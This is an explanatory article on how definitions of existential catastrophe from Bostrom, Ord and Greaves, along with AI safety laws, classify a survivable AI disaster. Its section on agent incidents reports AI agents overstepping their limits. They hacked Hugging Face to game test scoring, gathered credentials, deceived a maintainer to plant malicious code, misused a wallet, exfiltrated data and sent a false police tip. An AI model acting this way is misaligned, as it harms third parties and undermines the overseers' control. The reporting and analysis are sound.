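# Whether a severe but survivable AI disaster is an existential catastrophe: the definitions and what turns on them

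## What a severe but survivable AI disaster is

An existential catastrophe is, on the best-known accounts, the extinction of humanity or the permanent destruction of its long-term potential, meaning how good its future could still be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" to this debate in 2002, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave both terms shorter definitions in *The Precipice* (2020). People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use these terms differently. Some mean only extinction, while others include any permanent loss of potential, or any large loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

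If an AI system killed everybody, all of these writers would call it an existential catastrophe. They disagree about whether the term covers an AI disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people and leaves billions alive. Such a disaster would be deadlier than any war or epidemic on record, but the survivors might rebuild everything they had lost within a few generations.

### Risk, catastrophe and recovery

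An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that such an event happens. Many writers use "existential risk" for both, which can make their numbers hard to interpret. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed in a model of research accidents that each resulting pandemic had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". That could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand ends in extinction, or that one in ten thousand carries some risk of extinction. Beard and colleagues noticed the ambiguity and thought the second reading implausible, because any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of extinction.

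A global catastrophe is a disaster of worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers from it. An existential catastrophe that takes the form of a worldwide disaster is also a global catastrophe, but most conceivable global catastrophes are not existential. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, classifies a collapse of civilization as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse that people later reverse is still a global catastrophe.

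An existential catastrophe also does not have to look like a disaster while it happens. Ord, writing about climate change, dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst of the harm. The point of no return could also come after the worst of the harm. For example, an accident could kill millions of people in one year, and humanity could lose its future decades later through something the survivors did or failed to do.

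In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish a civilization-scale catastrophe from an existential outcome. They describe a sequence in which a hazardous process involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, people fail to intervene, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, preservation or recovery fails, and the outcome becomes existential. The order is illustrative, since some steps may coincide and a permanent loss may occur during the catastrophe itself, but each step needs its own evidence. They argue that a catastrophe of this size may stay non-existential if people survive, if enough of civilization's capacity remains or can return, and if people keep or can regain a meaningful say in what happens to them.

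### Reckless and power-seeking agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Much of the literature on AI catastrophe concerns agents that seek power, which means acting to gain or keep control over people and resources, often as a means to some other goal. Money, computers and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any large task. Sienicki and Sienicki, who cite Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of power-seeking AI, accept the argument that agents will therefore seek power only as a conditional one. They say it depends on an agent's objective and constraints, and they do not infer that every capable system will resist intervention. They also hold that a badly specified objective or an unsafe deployment is enough to cause catastrophic behaviour, even without malice.

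A reckless agent pursues its task without regard for harm but does not try to gain or keep control. It might kill as many people as a power-seeking agent would, but it has no reason to stop the survivors from rebuilding. A power-seeking agent that has won control does have a reason, because a recovered humanity could take that control away. Once a reckless agent's task ends, or the damage cuts off the electricity and networks it runs on, the survivors still have to deal with the destruction but no longer have to contend with the agent.

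Recovery is more likely after a disaster caused by a reckless agent than after one caused by an agent that seeks power. It is not guaranteed, because the damage may be too great to repair, or the survivors may respond in ways that close off their own future. The distinction between the two kinds of agent can also be unclear in practice, since an agent that cares only about its task may still acquire access and resources along the way. Even so, the reckless agent is the more useful test for a definition. If an AI system rules the world afterwards, nearly everyone who counts any outcome short of extinction as an existential catastrophe will count that one, and the harder question about survivors does not arise.

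### Four invented cases

The four cases below are hypothetical, not forecasts. In each, a reckless agent starts the disaster, and no AI system tries to stop humanity from recovering.

In the **10 per cent case**, an AI agent pursues a task recklessly, and about 830 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die before its operators stop it. Governments, courts, universities and industry are damaged but still work. Nothing in the case prevents a full recovery.

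In the **collapse case**, 90 per cent of humanity dies, or about 7.5 billion people. States fail, industry stops, and roughly 830 million people survive. The case leaves open whether they or their descendants rebuild, because people disagree about that question of fact.

In the **stagnation case**, about 830 million people die, as in the 10 per cent case. The survivors never regain advanced technology, either because they cannot or because they blame it for the disaster and ban it permanently.

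In the dictatorship case, the accident kills few people. Frightened governments give emergency powers to a single authority run by humans, which extends its rule over the whole world and never gives it up.

The 10 per cent case and the stagnation case have equal death tolls, so anyone who classifies them differently must be considering something besides deaths. The dictatorship case has far fewer deaths but still involves a permanent loss. The collapse case has by far the most deaths, and how it ends is unknown.

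The stagnation and dictatorship cases are permanent by assumption, but nobody living through one could be sure that it was permanent. A regime or a ban on advanced technology that has lasted a century may fall in the next. Calling either event existential soon after it happens is therefore a prediction, however firm the definition is.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

Legislators consider harm on a far smaller scale. California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026.

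The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, among other things.

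New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with different thresholds. It covered "critical harm", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amending text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals that article and substitutes California's "catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds of more than fifty people or more than $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe the amended act as the final version, effective January 1, 2027.

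A disaster that killed 10 per cent of people would cause 830 million deaths, more than 16 million times the Californian threshold. Neither statute's definition has a higher tier for larger disasters, and these laws hardly need one. Their thresholds help decide what large developers must assess, publish and report to the state, and a legislature that wants early warning has good reason to set them low. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

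The legal scale also differs from the existential one because it measures only the people hurt and property lost in one incident, not what happens to humanity afterwards. An event can therefore be "catastrophic" under these statutes without being close to existential. An event that some definitions count as existential can also fall below both legal thresholds. This would happen if the accident in the dictatorship case injured or killed forty people and destroyed little property, even though it led to permanent world rule.

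### What AI agents have done so far

AI agents have already acted recklessly, although the harm has so far been small. In the largest known incident, in July 2026, agents being tested at the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are estimates, because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

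The agents were trying to pass a test made up of hacking exercises from OpenAI, some of which were impossible. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

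Most of this closely fits the description of a reckless agent. The description fits less well with OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began to gather access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. That is a step towards power-seeking, even if the aim was to pass an exam. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar conduct in its own work that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking exercise with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software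 project and invented online identities to press a human maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had proper instructions. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents thought the setting was fictional. It attributes the behaviour to persistence, since the agents used deception to complete the task without being told to. AISI adds that in several instances only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding.

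Companies have disclosed more cases since. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report from October that draws on the magazine Fortune, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page. In one, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something its task required. In another, which OpenAI rates as critical, a model that had been asked to find public information entered an organization's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. Both happened in June, and OpenAI did not discover the payment until September. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

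In the latest disclosure, dated November 18, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article also lists earlier incidents at Anthropic in which one model deleted a real business's records and another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's conference that such losses of control are so far "occurring in cyberspace", though he thinks they could easily occur in financial markets.

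None of these accounts mentions a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The incidents are evidence about the first steps in Sienicki and Sienicki's chain, where an agent ignores limits and its actions reach real people, but they provide no example of harm spreading through the systems that keep people alive. The delays in detection are less reassuring. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, and three of the four June incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October went unnoticed until August or September.

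## Definitions that count only extinction

Under an extinction-only definition, a disaster that leaves a lasting group of survivors is at most a global catastrophe, however many people it kills. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves works out a careful version of this definition but then argues that it is too narrow.

### From the human species to Earth-originating life

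Greaves starts with the simplest definition: an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species. One problem is that humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life. If humanity lasted until then, its extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The definition therefore needs to cover only early, or "premature", extinction.

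The other fault is the reference to a biological species. Our descendants might evolve so far that biologists would no longer class them as *Homo sapiens*, and the species would then be extinct without anyone being harmed. Genetically enhanced people, AI systems or a competing species might also replace us. Greaves argues that none of this has to be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the replacements have the two properties that make humans special: a high degree of sentience, which gives humans a large capacity for well-being, and the intelligence to develop technology. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Bostrom gives a similar reason for defining humanity as intelligent life from Earth.

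The wording "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would fix the second fault but make the definition depend on location. If people had settled other planets and lived equally well there, they would survive the loss of Earth. But if all life from Earth died out, the survival of an unrelated alien civilization would not make up for it. Greaves therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

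Bostrom notes that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humanity is gone, and he does not count its fate as part of humanity's future. But that species would also originate on Earth, so under this wording it is unclear whether intelligent life from Earth would have gone extinct or only been interrupted. Convergence Analysis avoids the problem by writing "humanity or its 'descendants'" instead.

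### If AI systems outlive humanity

If an AI system killed every human being, that would be an existential catastrophe under the simplest wording, whatever the system was like. Under the repaired wording, it would depend on whether the surviving AI systems were both intelligent and sentient. If they were, intelligent, sentient life from Earth would still exist, so the killing of 8.3 billion people would not be an existential catastrophe.

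Greaves writes in a footnote that even a takeover by non-sentient AI, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then creates large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. This follows from her reason for the definition, which is that large numbers of such beings should exist throughout the long future. The definition's wording supports it less clearly, because all intelligent, sentient life from Earth would have disappeared for at least some time.

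Many people will reject these verdicts. Someone with a special concern for human beings can hold that their extinction is a catastrophe whatever replaces them. The repaired definition is also harder to apply than the simple one in the situation that worries people who study AI, because there is no agreed test for sentience in an AI system. This difficulty does not arise in the four invented cases, because humans survive in all of them.

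### The four cases and the border of extinction

None of the four cases is an existential catastrophe under this definition when it happens, because even the collapse case leaves hundreds of millions of people alive. A case would count as one only if the survivors later died out because of the disaster.

In the collapse case, the survivors could die out through famine or disease. Extinction could also follow in the stagnation case, but much more slowly. People who never regained advanced technology could not deflect a large asteroid or leave Earth before it became uninhabitable. If "premature" means earlier than the laws of physics require, their extinction would be premature, and the disaster would have helped to cause it. If it means within the next century or two, the period Greaves mentions when she introduces the subject, their extinction would come far too late to count. She does not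 set a cut-off, and whether the stagnation case counts depends on one.

The number of survivors raises a similar problem. An accident worse than any of the four might leave 8,300 people alive, or one in a million. Humanity would not be extinct, but the survivors might be too scattered, too old or too short of food to raise another generation. If they died out after sixty years, it would be natural to say the accident caused human extinction. If they lasted three hundred years and then died in an epidemic that a larger population would have survived, the accident would be one cause among several.

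An accident that made everybody sterile would be a clearer case. Nobody would die immediately, and the last person might live for another century, but extinction would already be certain unless someone found a cure. Anyone who dates the catastrophe to the day of the accident is counting events that make extinction certain as well as extinction itself. The fate of the 8,300 survivors would be uncertain, so an observer would have to predict it. Some forecasting studies avoid having to make this prediction by treating any population below a fixed number as extinct.

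### Reasons for counting only extinction

Outside these border cases, the definition is easy to check. Calling the dictatorship case existential requires a prediction, but an observer of the 10 per cent case could reject the label the next day, because billions of people would still be alive. Observers could only ever establish that extinction had not happened, since nobody would be left to confirm that it had.

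The definition also needs little moral theory. Greaves calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it contains no concepts of value, and she finds that, among existing definitions, only those based on premature extinction qualify. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord both suggested to her that such a definition might have advantages. It could be easier to use in scientific settings that discourage talk of value, and it would work differently where people disagree about values.

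Greaves doubts that either point settles the matter. Scientists can study particular events, such as an AI-related lock-in (an arrangement of power or values that can no longer be undone), in neutral terms even if the general concept is evaluative. People with different values will disagree either about which events count or about how bad those events are, and she does not think one disagreement is clearly easier to discuss than the other.

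Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, see the moral theory in the broader definitions as a political problem. They argue that the dominant approach has defined existential risk by a vision of value that most people do not hold, and they propose separating extinction risks from the ethics of extinction. This would let researchers estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on what makes a future good, though it does not commit Cremer and Kemp to using "existential catastrophe" for extinction alone. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, likewise reviews what could cause extinction, and notes that the existential category also includes irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios".

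The word "existential" seems to favour the narrow reading, since it refers to existence, and the well-known 2023 statement by AI researchers and company leaders names extinction as the risk. Greaves has some sympathy with this argument, but says it would be a reason to rename the broader concept, not to abandon it. She adds that the broader concept might also concern existence, in this case the existence of a flourishing future. She keeps the usual term for continuity.

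### Outcomes about as bad as extinction

Greaves's main objection is that the definition leaves out events that appear to be about as bad as extinction. She gives three examples:

- a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns;
- an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most future people live in very poor conditions;
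- extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support, without bringing extinction any nearer.

These cases all involve a huge reduction in the number of future people, in how well they live, or in both. If a change in climate cut the population that Earth could support from 8 billion to 80 million for the rest of human history, 99 per cent of future lives would never happen. An extinction-only definition puts this in the same class as a disaster from which everybody recovers, and puts the stagnation case in the same class as the 10 per cent case.

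The objection assumes that extinction would itself be enormously bad, and Greaves points out that philosophers dispute this. That claim follows naturally from totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the well-being in all the lives ever lived. It is less clear on person-affecting views, which, roughly, judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, because people who are never born cannot be harmed. People who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness may not regard extinction as bad at all. Others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us.

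Someone who holds one of these views may still be horrified by a permanent world dictatorship. An extinction-only definition would exclude the dictatorship, which that person certainly considers a catastrophe, but include extinction, which they may not. So the definition can be used to identify an event without moral theory, but treating that event as the worst requires a moral justification. Broader definitions face the same dispute. Greaves counts any event about as bad as premature extinction, and she acknowledges that this picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad.

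### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for setting extinction apart from other disasters is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

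Parfit's view is surprising if one considers only the deaths. In today's population of 8.3 billion, the war that kills 99 per cent would cause about 8.2 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add only 83 million. His reason is the long future that extinction would prevent. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the vast reduction in the possible sum of happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care most about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. The argument therefore does not depend on totalism, but it does require that what happens in the distant future matters a great deal.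 Rendall cites an estimate that the war that kills everyone would be about a million times worse than the one that leaves survivors.

The argument also depends on how likely the survivors of the smaller war are to recover. Suppose that the long future is worth far more than everything lost in the war itself, and that nearly all of that future value is lost if civilization never recovers. Let *p* be the chance of recovery after 99 per cent of people die. On average, that war destroys a share 1 − *p* of the future's value, and killing the remaining 1 per cent destroys the other share, *p*. The second loss is greater than the first only if *p* is more than about one half. If *p* is 0.9, the second loss is about nine times the first. If *p* is 0.2, the first loss is greater, which reverses Parfit's ranking.

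This makes his comparison weaker support for an extinction-only definition than it first appears. It gives a strong reason to treat extinction differently from the 10 per cent case, where nothing prevents recovery, but not from the stagnation case. People who value future science would lose most of what they care about if the survivors never regained advanced technology.

### How lay people compare the outcomes

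Parfit offered no data about what most people believe, but in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison to several groups. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. Participants who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse.

The main experiment had 1,251 British participants. Schubert and colleagues replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the smaller death toll from 99 to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers classed people who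 chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The control version gave only the three outcomes. Another version replaced people with zebras, and a third had the catastrophe sterilize people instead of killing them. A fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The last described an ideal future, without war, crime or depression, that humanity would reach unless everyone died. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and ideal-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

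The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 85.7 |
| Zebras | 44.3 | 34.6 | not used | not used |
| Sterilization | 46.6 | 28.8 | not used | not used |
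| Long-term reminder | 50.3 | 39.5 | not used | not used |
| Ideal future | 76.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 94.6 |

Parfit's guess about most people was correct for the control version. Schubert and colleagues explain the result by saying that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They designed the zebra and sterilization versions to weaken the concern for victims, and in Britain both roughly doubled the percentage. The evidence for this part of the explanation is weaker in the United States, where the effect of sterilization narrowly missed statistical significance. The zebra version may also have had an effect because people are more used to thinking of animals as species that need preserving.

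The long-term reminder had a clear effect in both countries, and the ideal future had a larger one. Schubert and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the future, but participants given the ideal-future version also read that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" after 80 per cent die. The reminder mentioned only the possibility of recovery, and the control version did not mention recovery. A participant who doubted that civilization could survive the loss of 80 per cent of humanity could therefore have given the control answer while caring as much about the future as Parfit did. The experiment did not vary recovery separately, so it cannot show how many people reasoned this way.

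The answers of the 71 committed participants are less informative than they look, because only 65 gave the expected ranking and many had probably met Parfit's argument before. Among the public, people who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues treat this as a hint that reflection moves people towards Parfit's view. In a Future of Life Institute commentary on the experiments, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), they conclude that lay views may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have hardly thought about the subject.

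A later study by an overlapping team also found that most people consider extinction bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two samples of Americans (185 and 251 people) and one sample of 143 people in China. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons that participants endorsed most strongly from a list included two long-term ones, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who died. Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the three-outcome comparison, but they recommend that future studies compare extinction with catastrophes that fall short of it.

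## Definitions that count permanent loss of potential

The best-known definitions of existential catastrophe, from 2002, 2013 and 2020, include both extinction and outcomes that leave people alive but cut off most of what they could have achieved. Greaves gives three such outcomes as objections to an extinction-only definition: a population stuck at subsistence level, a permanent tyranny and a permanently smaller humanity. Under all three definitions, whether a disaster counts depends on whether humanity can still recover, however many people have died.

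### Endurable and terminal risks

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would suffer. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. Bostrom puts an example in five of the six resulting cells and marks the sixth, for global and terminal risks, with an X for existential risk. He treats probability as a third dimension but leaves it off the diagram.

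| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

An outcome is terminal if it kills people or permanently takes away most of their chance to live as they would wish. A life sentence or permanent severe brain injury is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a whole people. An existential risk threatens everybody with a terminal outcome, which would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

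After an endurable disaster, people can recover or find ways to cope. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons, a temporary worldwide dark age, and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich. He adds that calling such events endurable does not make them acceptable, and that they could still be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

He then divides existential risks into four classes, three of which depend on the idea of posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours.

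- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden accident or act of destruction.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- **Shrieks:** humanity does become posthuman in some way, but achieves only a small fraction of the good that was open to it.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

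A disaster with human survivors fits most directly among the crunches. One route to a crunch is a collapse from which people cannot recover because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. Another is a world government, perhaps under a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement, that uses surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress. In 2002 Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang, and he advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

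### Technological maturity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revises the grid of scope and severity so that scope extends through time. A "trans-generational" harm affects humanity for numerous generations, and a "pan-generational" one affects all or almost all future generations. Severity now ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. A risk is existential only if it is both pan-generational and crushing. The new definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

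Technological maturity replaces posthumanity. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. It need not use every such capability, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly and easily. There are again four classes, based on whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does.

| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
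|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them | None |

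In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its technology and economic capacity and never regains them. Plateauing means progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In a recurrent collapse, civilization falls each time people rebuild it.

Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so he thinks anyone who calls a collapse permanent must explain what would prevent recovery. He suggests three possibilities: the permanent destruction of some critical resource, the irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilization and that nobody can erase. An AI accident might fit the third if the survivors' descendants kept rediscovering how to build the same sort of agent.

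An unconsummated realization is a future in which humanity has mature technology but fails to use it well. For instance, machines without consciousness might replace people and run a rich civilization that no one experiences. In an ephemeral realization, humanity uses the technology well at first, but its initial arrangements are bound to break down, perhaps because it splits into competing factions. Subsequent ruination is included mainly for completeness, since all people today can do about it is reach technological maturity safely.

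Bostrom calls extinction and permanent stagnation purely descriptive categories, so only flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement of value. A contented farming society that lasted until the Earth became uninhabitable would therefore count as permanent stagnation, however well its members lived. He accepts that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, although he expects most would be bad.

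### Ord's three types

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, leaves technological maturity out of the definition and speaks only of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord sorts catastrophes by what becomes locked in:

- extinction, which is a world without humans;
- unrecoverable collapse, which is a world without civilization;
- unrecoverable dystopia, which is a world where civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

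Ord says that his subject is not "new dark ages", though they would be terrible. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord also does not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

According to EA Forum's *Dystopia*, Ord further divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them: nobody (undesired), some people (enforced) or most people (desired). George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a familiar example of an enforced dystopia. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples of desired dystopias, including a world that never recognises some key form of injustice and a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion.

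If humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, Ord would also count as an existential catastrophe anything that permanently keeps humanity at its present level, such as an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer immediately but may lose a great deal later.

### Verdicts on the four cases

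| Case | 2002 definition | 2013 definition | 2020 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent case | Not existential: global and endurable | Not existential: not pan-generational | Not existential: potential survives |
| Collapse case, if people rebuild | Not existential: global and endurable | Not existential: a collapse that people reverse | Not existential: a new dark age |
| Collapse case, if they never rebuild | Existential: crunch | Existential: permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Existential: unrecoverable collapse |
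| Stagnation case | Existential: crunch | Existential: permanent stagnation | Existential, but the type is unclear |
| Dictatorship case | Existential: crunch or shriek | Existential: permanent stagnation or flawed realization | Existential: unrecoverable dystopia |

The accident in the 10 per cent case is crushing for the 830 million people it kills but endurable for humanity as a whole, because nothing prevents everyone else from recovering. The collapse case, which kills 7.5 billion people, is also endurable if the survivors rebuild, and it then belongs in the same cell of the 2002 grid as the thinning of the ozone layer. If they never rebuild, it is an existential catastrophe. Whether they would rebuild depends on farming, fuel and lost knowledge, and can't be determined from any of the definitions.

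Bostrom uses probability in a subjective sense, so a danger counts as an existential risk if nobody can rule out the worst outcome. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but he counts the test as an existential risk at the time. A reckless agent that might cause the collapse case would be an existential risk in the same sense, even if the survivors would in fact have recovered.

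The stagnation case fits less neatly into Ord's types than into Bostrom's classes. Cremer and Kemp read his "collapse" as a permanent return to life without agriculture. Civilization has not collapsed in that sense if survivors still farm, trade and live in towns, so the case would have to count as the irrevocable abandonment of progress. If survivors banned advanced technology because most of them wanted to, their society would be close to a desired dystopia.

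In the 2002 classification, a permanent world government is a crunch if it stops humanity from becoming posthuman, and a shriek if it permits posthumanity but allows only a small part of the good that such a society could contain. The corresponding outcomes in the 2013 scheme are plateauing and flawed realization. For Ord, such a government is most naturally an enforced dystopia. All these classifications assume that the regime wastes most of what humanity could have achieved. A world government that never gave up power but governed well might leave that potential largely intact, and it would then not count as an existential catastrophe.

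The death toll alone never determines whether a disaster is an existential catastrophe, but it can matter a great deal indirectly, because a small and scattered population may be less able to rebuild.

### How much loss is drastic

These definitions don't specify exactly how large the loss must be. Bostrom uses "dismally" to mean that humanity can realize only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord deliberately leaves his thresholds vague but says that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to his definition, and it proposes calling smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes". It adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

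Suppose the regime in the dictatorship case lasts until humanity dies out and lets people achieve only 30 per cent of the value they could have achieved without it. This 70 per cent loss is an existential catastrophe if a drastic loss is anything above half, but not if it has to exceed 90 per cent. Ord's wording suggests the stricter threshold, since 30 per cent of humanity's potential is hardly "very little".

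The result also depends on what the loss is measured against. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length are possible, or about 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for biological humans living throughout the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life. If humanity stayed on Earth for those billion years, it would therefore get only one part in 10¹⁶ of the larger total. If our potential includes space settlement and futures are valued by the amount of life in them, every permanently Earth-bound future is a nearly total loss, however happy it is.

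The stagnation case looks quite different when compared with other futures on Earth. If its survivors could support a billion people indefinitely, they might lose almost nothing in population. They could still lose a great deal in health, knowledge and protection from natural disasters, but one would have to weigh those losses before calling the total loss drastic.

Some recent work sets an even more demanding standard. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) builds on the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value unless there are serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that humanity could avoid catastrophe in the near term and still fall far short of what is possible. If both are right, and a "drastic" loss means ending up far below the best achievable future, many futures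 without a disaster involve a drastic loss.

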